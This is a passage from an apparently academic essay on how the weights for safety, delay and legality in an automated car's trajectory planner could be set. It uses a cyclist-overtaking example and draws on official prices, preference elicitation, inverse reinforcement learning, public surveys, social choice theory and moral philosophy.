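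Britain relies on surveys instead. The Department for Transport's *Understanding and Valuing Impacts of Transport Investment* describes how researchers estimated values of time by choice modelling. They asked people to choose between hypothetical journeys that differed in time and cost, and used a statistical model to find the price of time that best fit those choices. They then applied the results to national travel data.

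The American department's training slides combine such prices in an example about a railway crossing, where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes. A bridge would save travel time worth $403,155 a year, at 1.52 people per car, and prevent deaths valued at $9.59 million a year, at $13.7 million each. A planner whose weights are in money does the same calculation for one manoeuvre at a time.

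### How official prices go wrong

The American guidance acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, so their wages may not show what they would accept for the true risk. The price of a bicycle helmet reveals little about the value of safety, because buyers also care about style and comfort and cannot choose from a continuous range of prices and risks. Surveys can describe the risks exactly, but the amounts people offer to pay do not reliably rise in proportion to the risk removed. If someone offers $1,000 to remove a risk of one in 10,000 and only $1,200 to remove twice that risk, the value of a statistical life is $10 million by the first answer and $6 million by the second.

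A planner also applies these prices to people and situations that the studies did not cover. The wage studies measure the extra pay workers accept for taking a risk themselves, while the car imposes a risk on a cyclist who gets nothing in return.

The price of time is also hard to set. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, compares its price of $16.45 an hour with the federal $21.80. Part of the gap is due to inflation, because the Californian figure is in 2021 dollars. Adjusting it by the factor Caltrans applies to wages brings it to nearly $19. Caltrans also notes that federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting for public transport. If a modeller treated time spent behind a cyclist as waiting rather than travelling, the price of the delay would double.

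It is also unclear whether fifty seconds are worth fifty times as much as one second, or anything to a passenger who would not notice them. Small time savings came up as a separate issue in the British consultation on values of time, summarised in the Department for Transport's *Understanding and Valuing the Impacts of Transport Investment*. The American calculation for the railway crossing multiplies waiting time by a fixed rate, so a two-minute wait costs a thirtieth as much as an hour's wait.

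Governments also change prices for reasons unrelated to new measurements. In May 2025, the American department stopped recommending a price for carbon dioxide emissions, citing an executive order. Caltrans lists $48 a ton in its own values and zero in the federal ones. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, an American regulator, decided to value children's lives at double the adult rate. One economist had objected that the approach had "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026.

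### Pricing the cyclist example

To price the four plans, suppose a serious injury costs $1.5 million and an hour of delay costs $18, both close to the official figures. A risk of one serious injury per million manoeuvres then costs $1.50 per manoeuvre, and a second of delay costs half a cent. A second over the solid line costs an unknown amount, *p* dollars.

| Plan | Injuries | Delay | Time over the line | Total in dollars |
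|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B: squeeze past | 3.00 | 0.025 | 0 | 3.025 |
| C: cross, wide gap | 0.45 | 0.05 | 5*p* | 0.50 + 5*p* |
| D: cross partly | 1.80 | 0.04 | 3*p* | 1.84 + 3*p* |

Plans B and D cost more than A whatever the price *p* of each second over the line. Plan C is cheaper than A if its five seconds over the line cost less than ten cents in total. The car therefore crosses the line if *p* is below 2 cents and follows the cyclist if it is above that.

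At these prices, one injury per million manoeuvres counts as much as 300 seconds of delay, three times as much as under the invented weights. Because plan C's extra risk now costs more, the car crosses the line only if each second over it costs less than two cents, the price of four seconds of delay. Under the invented weights, the limit was eight seconds of delay.

The official price of time is per person, so three passengers raise the threshold for *p* from 2 cents to 12. In an empty car, nobody loses time in this model, so the car stays behind the cyclist even if crossing the line is free. The official price of an injury is probably too low, because the harm model described earlier counts every injury that is serious or worse, including deaths. If one in ten of these injuries were a death and the rest were serious, the average price would be about $2.8 million, and the car would again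 stay behind the cyclist, whatever the price of crossing the line.

The choice between A and C still depends on *p*, the price of a second on the wrong side of a solid line, and none of these official prices covers that. Cost-benefit analysis prices the effects of driving, such as crashes, delay and pollution, but not the breach of a rule. A modeller could use the expected fine. If a driver expected to pay $100 once in every thousand such crossings, each crossing would cost ten cents, or 2 cents per second for plan C. But *p* would then be zero on any road without police or cameras, and it would reflect the chance of being caught rather than the value of obeying the law.

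### Asking decision makers

Where no market or official price exists, an analyst can ask people directly. The standard account is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In their simplest model, the analyst scores each measure from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, then looks for the scaling constants to multiply the scores by before adding them. The model is valid only if a person's trade-off between two measures does not depend on the levels of the others. It would not fit someone who would accept more delay to avoid an injury on a legal manoeuvre than on an illegal one.

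In a direct trade-off question, the analyst asks at what point two options become equally good. One manoeuvre might carry a risk of 0.3 injuries per million and another 0.2, and the analyst asks how much longer the second could take before the respondent stopped preferring it. If the answer is 30 seconds, then 0.1 injuries per million are worth 30 seconds, and one injury per million is worth 300 seconds, the same rate the official prices gave. The method yields an exchange rate in one step, but few people have thought about risks this small, and 10 or 100 seconds might seem just as reasonable to them.

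Swing weighting questions are easier to answer. The analyst describes an imaginary plan that matches the worst of the four plans on every measure, with 2.0 injuries per million, 60 seconds of delay and 5 seconds over the line. The respondent chooses which measure they would most like to improve from its worst level to its best, and this improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. They then score the other swings relative to that one. The analyst divides each swing's points by the size of the swing to get the measure's weight.

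| Measure | Swing | Points | Points per unit | In seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per million | 2.0 to 0.2 | 100 | 55.6 | 306 |
| Seconds of delay | 60 to 5 | 10 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Seconds over the line | 5 to 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

These invented answers price crossing the line at 5.5 seconds of delay, or 2.75 cents at half a cent per second, and the car follows the cyclist. If the respondent gives the line 3 points instead of 5, the price falls to 1.65 cents and the car crosses. Few people could say with confidence which of the two numbers matches their view.

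The weights should depend on the range of outcomes across the plans. If the modeller drops plan B from the list, the worst injury rate falls from 2.0 to 1.2, so the swing in injuries is little more than half as large and should get fewer points relative to the other swings. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when ranges change. A respondent who keeps the same points after B is removed now values one injury per million at 520 seconds of delay instead of 306, despite learning nothing new about injuries from the removal of a plan that nobody would choose. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney describes assigning weights without regard to ranges as the most common critical mistake in setting priorities.

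Experiments have also shown that splitting one measure into several biases the weights, because people tend to give the parts more weight in total than the whole. A questionnaire that lists broken bones, head injuries and cuts separately will therefore tend to produce a safer car than one that lists only "injuries".

How the question is asked can also reverse the answer. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), described two road safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose took the safer programme, which implies that they valued avoiding a casualty at more than $614,000. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in so that the two were equally good. Only about 4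 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme. People who have to choose seem to favour the more prominent value, while people who have to match amounts focus more on how much of one value they would trade for the other. A modeller who wants a cautious or a fast car could therefore find a respectable method that supports that preference.

Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller judgements. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, respondents rate how much more important one value is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose someone rates safety 9 times as important as time and 3 times as important as legality, and legality 3 times as important as time. The weights for safety, legality and time are then in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. A program can check the answers for consistency, in this case by confirming that 3 times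 3 equals 9. But even consistent answers about importance have no units. Applied to injuries per million and seconds, these weights would make one injury per million worth nine seconds of delay, and the car would squeeze past the cyclist.

Comparing whole plans avoids this problem. Let the weight on delay be 1, the weight on injuries *w* and the weight on the line *l*. Someone who prefers A to B considers 1.8 injuries per million worse than 55 seconds of delay, so *w* is above 30.6. If they also prefer C to A, then 0.1*w* + 5*l* is below 50. Both the invented weights and the official prices with a small *l* satisfy these conditions, as does any *w* between 31 and 500 if *l* is 0. Each further comparison narrows the range, provided that the respondent answers consistently.

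### Learning weights from behaviour

A program can look for weights that fit many such choices. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain a person's observed behaviour, assuming that the person pursues that reward as well as they can. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this approach to learn a "value system", which here amounts to a set of weights.

They divide the work into two tasks. The program first learns what each value means in the given setting from experts' judgements about which of two courses of action better serves that value alone. This produces a separate reward for each value at each step, which the program adds up over the whole journey. It then observes an individual's choices and looks for the positive weights that best explain them. They tested this in two simulations, one of a road network modelled on Shanghai's and one involving firefighters.

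Inferring weights from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. If a person always chooses action *a* over *b* and *c*, any reward that puts *a* first fits the observations, and nobody can tell whether the person prefers *b* to *c*. Comparisons between pairs of options help because they can include options that nobody would choose, but they may not show how much better one option is than another. Correlated values make the weights harder to identify, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge for their road network. In the cyclist example, a driver who only ever chooses between A and C reveals something about how heavily they weigh the extra risk and the crossing together, but not how heavily they weigh each one.

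People's choices are also poor evidence of their values if they act out of habit, misjudge the gap or fear a fine. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people choose rationally, based primarily on the values in the model, and leave how well this describes real people to future work. They suggest handling fines by adding to their model of the environment the chance that someone detects and punishes a violation, so that a ticket is a possible consequence of crossing the line. In principle, this would separate the fear of a fine from respect for the rule, but the modeller would have to know how likely drivers think they are to be caught.

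*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from individuals to groups. Each person compares pairs of journeys and says which they prefer overall and which is better for each value. The program learns one shared meaning for each value and sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights and plan.

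Two scores describe how well the clusters fit. Representativeness is the average share of comparisons in which a cluster's weights produce the same answer as the people in it gave. Conciseness is the share of comparisons in which the two most similar clusters produce different answers, so it is low when two clusters are nearly the same. Giving each person a separate cluster could make representativeness perfect, but conciseness would be close to zero if two people had almost the same views. With too few clusters, the weights would misrepresent many people.

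For the car behind the cyclist, such a program might find one group that would cross the line to save a few seconds and another that would hardly ever cross it. That is more informative than an average that fits neither group, but the car can carry out only one plan, and combining the groups' weights is a separate problem. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. They probably do for delay, but the disagreement described earlier, over whether compliance comes in degrees, is about what compliance means. The researchers tested the method in synthetic environments, so it has not yet produced weights that a carmaker could use.

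### Public surveys

The best-known survey of what people want from automated cars is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. Participants decided whom a car with failed brakes should hit. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They varied nine features of the scenarios, including how many people would die, their age and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and estimated how much each feature changed the chance that participants would spare someone. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though their strength differed between groups of countries.

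These results help little in setting weights for ordinary driving. Every outcome in the experiment is certain and somebody always dies, so the answers cannot show how much delay people would accept to avoid an injury risk of 0.1 per million. The scenarios vary whether the pedestrians obey the law, but not whether the car does. The participants were volunteers, many of them young men with a university education. A carmaker could not simply adopt the preference for sparing the young, because ethics committees reject choices based on age.

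Surveys about ordinary manoeuvres come closer to providing the weights. In *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans an interactive picture of everyday traffic situations and asked how an automated car should drive. Participants considered more than avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that a planner that protects only its passengers would be less cautious towards others than many passengers want.

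Such a survey could in principle provide the missing value of *p*. Respondents would choose between plans A and C with varying delays and times over the line, and a choice model would estimate *p* the way British researchers estimate the value of time. The surveys described so far, including the one in Geisslinger's thesis, do not go this far. The wording would matter a great deal, since "crossing a solid line" and "giving the cyclist more room" can describe the same manoeuvre.

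### Leaving it to a regulator or a panel

Public authorities already make such trade-offs, usually without stating a rate. Suppose an authority lowers the speed limit on a road with ten million journeys a year, and each journey takes 30 seconds longer. The total delay is about 83,000 hours a year, worth $1.5 million at $18 an hour. If the authority expects to prevent one serious injury a year, it is accepting a price of $1.5 million per injury prevented. If it expects to prevent one every two years, the price is $3 million. An analyst could work out weights from many such decisions, but officials may have had other reasons, such as reducing noise, and different decisions may imply very different prices.

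Explicit decisions tend to be expressed in words instead of numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a United Nations requirement that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", which gives no figure for what is tolerable. They designed their algorithm to follow 20 recommendations from a European Commission expert group, but somebody still has to set the weights. They want society to debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. They leave room for weights that differ between cultures or even individuals, but say more research is needed on whether this is admissible.

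A regulator could announce a value for *p*, and every manufacturer would use the same one. But if it published a price of 1 cent per second, drivers and carmakers would conclude that anyone in enough of a hurry may cross a solid line. A regulator who rejects that idea should instead rank the rule above saving time.

A panel can consider reasons as well as numbers. The five economists who advised the American transport department agreed on which evidence to trust but did not name a value of a statistical life. The department made the remaining choices, including the use of a single national value regardless of age or income. A panel of citizens could do something similar for the solid line. Its members would hear from and question cyclists, drivers, police and engineers, discuss the case, and then answer swing questions that show the actual ranges. They would have to consider consequences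 that people answering alone may overlook, such as those for oncoming drivers who rely on the line. However, the organisers' choice of witnesses can influence the result, confident speakers can dominate the discussion, and a second panel might choose a different number.

None of these sources has yet provided a weight for each second spent over the line, although a modeller could obtain one by asking people or having an authority decide. The table compares what each source requires and how it can fail.

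| Source | What it needs | Whose values it captures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official prices | Data on wages, deaths and earnings, or travel surveys | Workers who accept pay for risk, and average travellers | Workers misjudge risks, governments change prices, and offences have no price |
| Questions to decision makers | People willing to answer, and the range of each measure | The people the analyst asks | People ignore ranges, and their answers depend on the form of the question |
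| Observed behaviour | Many recorded choices and a model of the alternatives | The people observed | Many sets of weights fit, and habit or fear of fines looks like a value |
| Public surveys | A representative sample and realistic scenarios | The people who respond | Volunteers differ from the public, and dilemmas leave out time and probability |
| Regulator or panel | Legal authority, or balanced evidence and time to discuss it | Officials or panel members, on behalf of the public | Decisions remain vague, and another government or panel may decide differently |

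## Whether the weights can be more than subjective

The weights a modeller uses always come from particular people, whether workers who accept extra pay for danger, survey respondents, or officials. A cyclist whom the car has just overtaken on plan C could therefore object that the weights behind the manoeuvre are subjective. The word "subjective" covers three different complaints.

- **The weights vary between people.** *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes how drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and policymakers may disagree about whether safety, legality or efficiency comes first.
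- **The weights are arbitrary.** The manufacturer could have picked other numbers with just as much reason.
- **Nothing could make a weight correct.** Nobody who sets one can then be mistaken.

A weight may be called subjective because it varies between people, because it is arbitrary, or because it has no correct value, and answering one of these complaints may not answer the others. If every road user in a country agreed that a second over the solid line costs 3 cents, the weight would not vary, but it might still be arbitrary. Drivers in Britain, for example, agree to keep left without thinking that the left is the better side. A weight can also vary without being arbitrary, since a cyclist with brittle bones has a good reason to weigh a collision more heavily than other cyclists do. And a regulator who arrives at 3 cents after a careful inquiry has reasons for the number, but has not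 shown that there is a correct one.

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie defended the view behind the last complaint. He thought that moral disagreements reflect different ways of life rather than better and worse perceptions of the same moral facts, and that such facts would be unlike anything else we know of. He denied that a standard itself could be correct, but accepted that a judgement can be plainly true or false once people have agreed on a standard, as when judges grade apples. At the official prices and 3 cents per second over the line, plan A costs 60 cents and plan C costs 65, so anyone who calls C cheaper is mistaken.

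### Weights as moral facts

Extreme cases are the best evidence against Mackie. Suppose a planner's weights allowed a thousand serious injuries to save one passenger one second. Most people would call those weights wrong even if the manufacturer, the passengers and a majority of voters approved. People who change their minds about such a question usually say that they were mistaken, not that their tastes have changed. Disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer, since historians also disagree about facts.

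But extreme cases only rule out extreme weights. In the priced example, the car's choice depends on whether *p*, the price of a second over the line, is above or below 2 cents. Nobody knows how to find out whether the morally correct price is 1.5 cents or 2.5. Someone who believes in moral facts can reply that these facts are imprecise and permit any price within some range. If that range includes 2 cents, the facts do not settle whether the car should overtake.

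People who believe in moral facts also disagree about which theory describes them. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) presents a planner that accounts for this disagreement. In its test case, Hal urgently needs insulin and could take some of Carla's. The planner evaluates each policy separately under several theories, including one that counts only Hal's interests, one that counts only Carla's wellbeing, an absolute ban on stealing, and a rule that allows stealing with compensation. It keeps the non-dominated policies and chooses among them by comparing arguments for and against each. This avoids an exchange rate between the theories, but somebody has to decide when an objection based on one theory defeats an objection based on another, and that decision also needs a justification.

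### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Perhaps no single weighting could be correct, because some options can't be ranked exactly. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good. This is a stronger condition than lacking a common unit. Injuries and seconds have no common unit, but everyone can agree that preventing a death is worth a one-second delay.

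The main argument for incommensurability is the small-improvement argument, which Ruth Chang discusses in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997). Applied to the cyclist, it runs as follows:

1. A careful person who knows all the figures judges that plan A is not better than plan C, and that C is not better than A.
2. Plan A+ is exactly like A, except that it takes 59 seconds instead of 60. A+ is therefore better than A.
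3. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C, so A+ would be better than C.
4. The person judges that A+ is not better than C, because one second is too little to settle the matter.
5. So A and C are not equally good. Since neither is better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

No single value of *p* fits these judgements, but a range of values does. At exactly 2 cents, A and C both cost 60 cents, so A+ is cheaper than both at 59.5. At any other price, either A or C is cheaper than the other. If *p* may be anything from 1 to 4 cents, however, C costs between 55 and 70 cents, and neither A nor A+ is cheaper than C throughout the range. Plan A would have to take less than fifty seconds to be cheaper than C at every price.

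Critics question whether the person's judgements are right, since one plan may be slightly better even if the person cannot tell. John Broome has suggested instead that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases there is no definite answer to whether one option is better.

Chang herself thinks that such options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. But Mozart is certainly more creative than a very bad painter. A series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step could make a painter no longer comparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart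 too.

If the people setting *p* are merely ignorant of the right value, better questions might bring them closer to it. If A and C are incommensurable or on a par, there may be no right value. Raz holds that reason then makes both options eligible and that a person may simply choose one. Chang adds that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. That is a plausible account of choosing a career, but if a carmaker committed itself to plan C, the cyclist would bear the risk.

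### Do choices reveal an exchange rate?

Economists often reply that every choice implies an exchange rate. Whether a car overtakes or waits, its makers have traded risk against time. They are acting as if they had weights, so they might as well state them.

In the priced example, however, a car that chooses A over C shows only that *p* is above 2 cents. The price could be 3 cents or $30. Further choices can narrow the range. If the same car crosses the line when following would take 90 seconds, A would have cost 75 cents, so *p* is below 5 cents. But a car that never crosses provides no upper bound. If it follows for ten minutes, its choice shows that *p* is above 56 cents, and longer delays raise this lower bound. A planner that ranks the law above saving time behaves in exactly the same way, yet it has no exchange rate between the two.

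Even these bounds assume the official prices for injuries and time. More importantly, bounding a weight does not justify it. If a driver regularly passes cyclists with a few centimetres to spare, we can infer that the driver places a low value on their safety, but not that this value is right. The economists' reply shows that a manufacturer cannot escape responsibility for a trade-off by leaving it unstated, but it gives no reason to prefer one trade-off to another.

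### Weights as the preferences of those affected

The people who gain or lose are a natural source of such reasons, since the passenger knows what a minute is worth to her and the cyclist knows how a close pass feels. A company would need a very good reason to override both of them. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) defends asking the public. It cites the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that any theory of justice must be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice.

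Their main opponent is the philosopher John Harris, who attacked the Moral Machine experiment in 2020. "Majorities are not necessarily right," he wrote, comparing the experiment to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. He argued that public morality develops over a long time through history, literature and experience, while the experiment collected thoughtless answers as if from a computer game.

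Paulo and colleagues reply that philosophers are not necessarily right either, and that research has found no level of expertise at which the order and wording of questions stop influencing moral judgements. They also point out that if relativism is true, and moral truth depends on a group's beliefs and practices, then evidence about those beliefs is relevant to moral truth. These replies show that surveys should not be ignored, but not that the most popular answer is right. Even a relativist may doubt that thirteen quick choices between victims reveal a community's practices.

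Paulo and colleagues also accept that majority judgements lose their authority when they are directed against an identifiable minority, for example if a population that is 70 per cent elderly votes to spare the elderly. A vote on how much danger to cyclists is acceptable to save drivers a minute comes close to such a case if most voters drive and few cycle.

Survey answers also depend on which options the survey offers. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that 96.1 per cent of participants wanted cars to save children rather than elderly people when they had to favour one group. When participants could also choose equal treatment, only 22.2 per cent favoured children. But equal treatment was the only option that did not mention killing. In a second study with different wording, 38.8 per cent favoured children.

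Researchers disagree about what the second study found on saving more lives rather than fewer. Paulo and colleagues report that 81.6 per cent preferred to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reads the supplementary data the other way round. The chapter by Paulo and colleagues contains evidence for both readings. In the first study, 60 per cent favoured saving more lives, and it would be odd if the new wording had cut that figure to 17.9 per cent while raising the figure for children, which supports the reported result. But Paulo and colleagues also write that participants largely preferred equal treatment, with obedience to the law as the only exception, which fits Hölzer's reading.

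Reviewing a later book, Hölzer warns against inferring what people ought to do from data about what they think. In it, Paulo and Kirchmair recommend a method called "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", which first filters out biased preferences. A policy then has more support the more it reflects the remaining preferences and the better it fits established moral theories. Hölzer objects that the method leaves the balance between the two largely unspecified. A regulator choosing between a popular policy and one that fits the theories better would still have to decide how much weight to give popularity and how much to give fit with theory.

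### Combining many people's weights

Even if preferences should decide, people have different ones and the car can carry out only one plan. Suppose a cyclist, a passenger and a police officer each give a second of delay a weight of 1, but differ on injuries per million and seconds over the line. Their invented weights give these totals:

| Person | Weight on injuries | Weight on the line | A | B | C | Order of preference |
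|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 100 | 10 | 80 | 205 | 90 | A, C, B |
| Passenger | 10 | 1 | 62 | 25 | 18 | C, B, A |
| Police officer | 10 | 12 | 62 | 25 | 73 | B, A, C |

The cyclist and the officer prefer A to C. The cyclist and the passenger prefer C to B. The passenger and the officer prefer B to A. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person ranks the plans consistently.

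Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
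- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

No rule meets all four conditions, so at least one has to be dropped. One option is to assume that people's rankings are similar enough. Duncan Black showed that majority voting works if everyone can place the plans on the same line, say from cautious to bold, and likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite. The rankings of the three people above don't fit this pattern, because each of the three plans is somebody's last choice. A regulator could avoid the cycle only by leaving out one of the three people.

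A second way out is to let other options affect the comparison of two plans. Suppose each person gives zero points to their last choice, one point to the choice above it, and so on. Plans A, B and C then tie with three points each. If plan D is added to the list, C and D get five points each, and A and B get four. Plan D breaks the tie between the other three and shares first place, even though no set of positive weights could select it. Whoever draws up the list of plans can therefore influence the result.

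The regulator could also accept an incomplete ranking and prefer one plan to another only if everyone does. These three people do not agree on any pair of plans, so the car would get no instruction. Letting one authority decide would give the car an instruction, but it would not come from combining people's preferences.

The most promising way out uses more information than rankings contain, namely how strongly people prefer one plan to another. John Harsanyi proved a theorem of this kind in 1955. He assumed that each individual's preferences between risky options satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a number $U_i$ represents how good an option is for person $i$ and the person prefers whatever has the highest expected $U_i$. He assumed that the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.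 It follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum:

$$W=\sum_i a_i U_i$$

The theorem does not determine the weights $a_i$, even though it appears to prove that weighted sums are right, because each person's utility can be multiplied by any positive number without changing their preferences. To fix the weights, somebody has to compare one person's gains with another's losses.

For the three people in the table, that comparison determines which plan wins. If a regulator averages their weights, injuries get 40 and the line about 7.7. Plan C then wins with the lowest total, 60, against 68 for A and 85 for B. But the regulator could instead rescale each person's weights so that an injury per million counts as 1 and delay varies, which would leave everyone's exchange rates and preferences unchanged. The average weights would then be 1 for injuries, 0.07 for delay and 0.47 for the line,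 and B would win with 2.35, against 3.33 for C and 4.4 for A. The first method assumes that a second of delay matters equally to everyone, while the other assumes that an injury does. No choice by any of the three people could show which assumption is right.

Harsanyi's assumptions are also open to dispute. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that they leave no room for fairness in how a risk is assigned. If one of two cyclists must bear a risk, and it is equally bad whichever of them does, the assumptions imply that tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one. Many people would think the coin toss fairer. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but a nervous cyclist and a confident driver may not.

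### Weights from a fair public procedure

Even if people's preferences cannot simply be added up, a fair procedure might produce weights that everyone has reason to accept. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguishes two kinds of procedure. A criminal trial tries to establish whether the accused is guilty, which is a fact independent of the trial, so even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. There is no independently correct way to divide money among gamblers, so any division that results from fair bets they freely make is fair.

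At the extremes, a procedure for setting *p* could resemble a trial, which can reach the wrong result even when it is conducted fairly. A vote that gave cyclists' safety no weight would be wrong in this way. Between 1 and 4 cents, the procedure could resemble fair gambling, where any result is fair if the rules were followed, because there may be no single correct price. A cyclist who wanted 4 cents and got 1 would then have a reason to accept the result without believing that 1 cent is the true price, since she had the same say as everyone else and can raise the matter again. This answers the charge that the number is arbitrary, though people's own weights will still differ.

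Geisslinger and colleagues leave their planner's weights open and write that these should result from a "social consensus agreed upon by all road users". But requiring all road users to agree would give each of them a veto, and any weaker rule faces Arrow's problem. The equal weights in their simulations are not neutral either, since their effect depends on the scale of each term.

In his thesis, Geisslinger tried to make the weights fair by using another of Rawls's ideas, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. He surveyed 247 people who did not know which road user they would be. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare. The respondents gave the most weight to average risk, as Harsanyi would have expected. Geisslinger acknowledges that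 they were not representative. They also answered a questionnaire, so they did not hear each other's reasons as cyclists and drivers would in a public procedure.

The planner computes a new trajectory ten times a second, so nobody can consent to each decision. In the thesis, Geisslinger suggests that people could instead consent in advance to the principles and weights.

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the algorithm in their 2023 article, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Apart from their criticism, the formula raises a difficulty because its principles come from conflicting theories. Rawls presented his theory as an alternative to utilitarianism, and he applied it to the basic institutions of a society, not to the worst injury that a manoeuvre might cause. Neither theory provides a ratio for weighing average risk against the greatest possible harm.

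Geisslinger and his co-authors had already made a philosophical case for their approach in 2021, arguing for an "ethics of risk" and for translating ethical requirements into equations. Geisslinger's thesis, submitted in October 2023, defends the result as engineering. He writes that philosophers tend to look for final, consistent theories while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the algorithm as a first suggestion to open a discussion. That is a good reason to build and test such a planner, but not a reason for a cyclist to accept its weights. W. D. Ross, a pluralist who believed in several basic duties, would not have objected to combining principles. But he thought that only judgement in the particular case could settle conflicts between duties, and a fixed set of weights replaces that judgement with a formula.

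### Refusing to weigh

Some philosophers think that a planner should not weigh lives against anything. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a man instead of a girl because he has the better chance of survival. They argue that the right to life is not comparable with other values, such as economic gain, or with other lives. They consider optimisation incompatible with the core of a humane constitutional democracy because it adds up and trades off values. German law gives this view some support, since the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law in 2006 that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground.

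There are several objections to pricing life in particular. Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, which something equivalent can replace, from persons, who have dignity and no equivalent. Raz argues similarly that someone who would trade a friend for the right sum of money does not understand what friendship is. A more practical objection is that richer people can pay more for safety, so prices based on what people will pay would make their lives count for more. The American transport department avoids this by using one national value, which is a moral decision rather than a result of market prices.

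Defenders of official prices answer that the prices apply to small reductions in risk, not to people. If an authority refuses to use any price, it may spend $20 million to prevent one death on a famous bridge while rejecting a $1 million crossing that would prevent another. This is a strong reason to compare the two projects, but it does not show how much the authority should spend in total.

Refusing to use exchange rates also does not remove the need to compare values. Grandi and colleagues define a moral conflict as a problem in which no plan satisfies all of an agent's values. Giving up as few values as possible does not always resolve such a conflict. If an agent's only values are "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and it can satisfy just one, this rule cannot choose between killing someone and leaving a door open, because each gives up one value. Grandi and colleagues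 therefore rank values by priority, which avoids trading them off but still requires a judgement about which matters more.

Small risks are a harder problem for those who refuse to weigh risks to life against other benefits. If no benefit could justify a risk to life, driving would never be permissible. They can reply that choosing a victim is different from imposing small risks under rules that benefit everyone. Two drivers who pass each other impose similar risks and enjoy similar benefits, so each has reason to accept the rules. This argument is much weaker for cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that there would hardly be any traffic deaths without motorised road users, so a cyclist bears far more risk than she imposes.

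Paulo and colleagues add that refusing to choose between groups does more harm in traffic than in the rare emergencies that courts have considered, because regulators of self-driving cars are writing rules for situations that are very likely to occur. If a rule forbids choosing between two groups when the car could save one, both may die so that the law can remain "blameless".

### Reasons that people can challenge

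Health authorities face a similar problem when they decide which treatments to fund. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed that such decisions are legitimate if the authority publishes them with its reasons, fair-minded people consider those reasons relevant, people can appeal, and somebody enforces these conditions. A regulator could set *p* in the same way. This would not show that *p* is the true price, but it would give critics something definite to test.

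A first check on the weights is whether they are consistent. Suppose a company's cars wait 30 seconds on country roads to prevent 0.1 cyclist injuries per million manoeuvres, but will not wait 10 seconds in town for the same reduction. If the cars make equally many such manoeuvres in both places, reversing the policy would leave the total number of injuries unchanged and save 20 seconds for each pair of manoeuvres, one in the country and one in town. The company can keep its policy only if it can name a difference between the two kinds of road that justifies the longer wait. But a company could be consistently careless, so consistency does not determine how much an injury should count.

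Publishing the weights matters because manufacturers have hidden dangers before. Cooper and Levy cite General Motors, which concealed a faulty ignition switch for ten years. At least 124 people died as a result. But critics would also need to know how well a car detects different people. Hölzer notes that sensors have more difficulty detecting small objects, which puts children at a disadvantage. A car could therefore give every pedestrian's injuries the same weight and still protect adults better than children.

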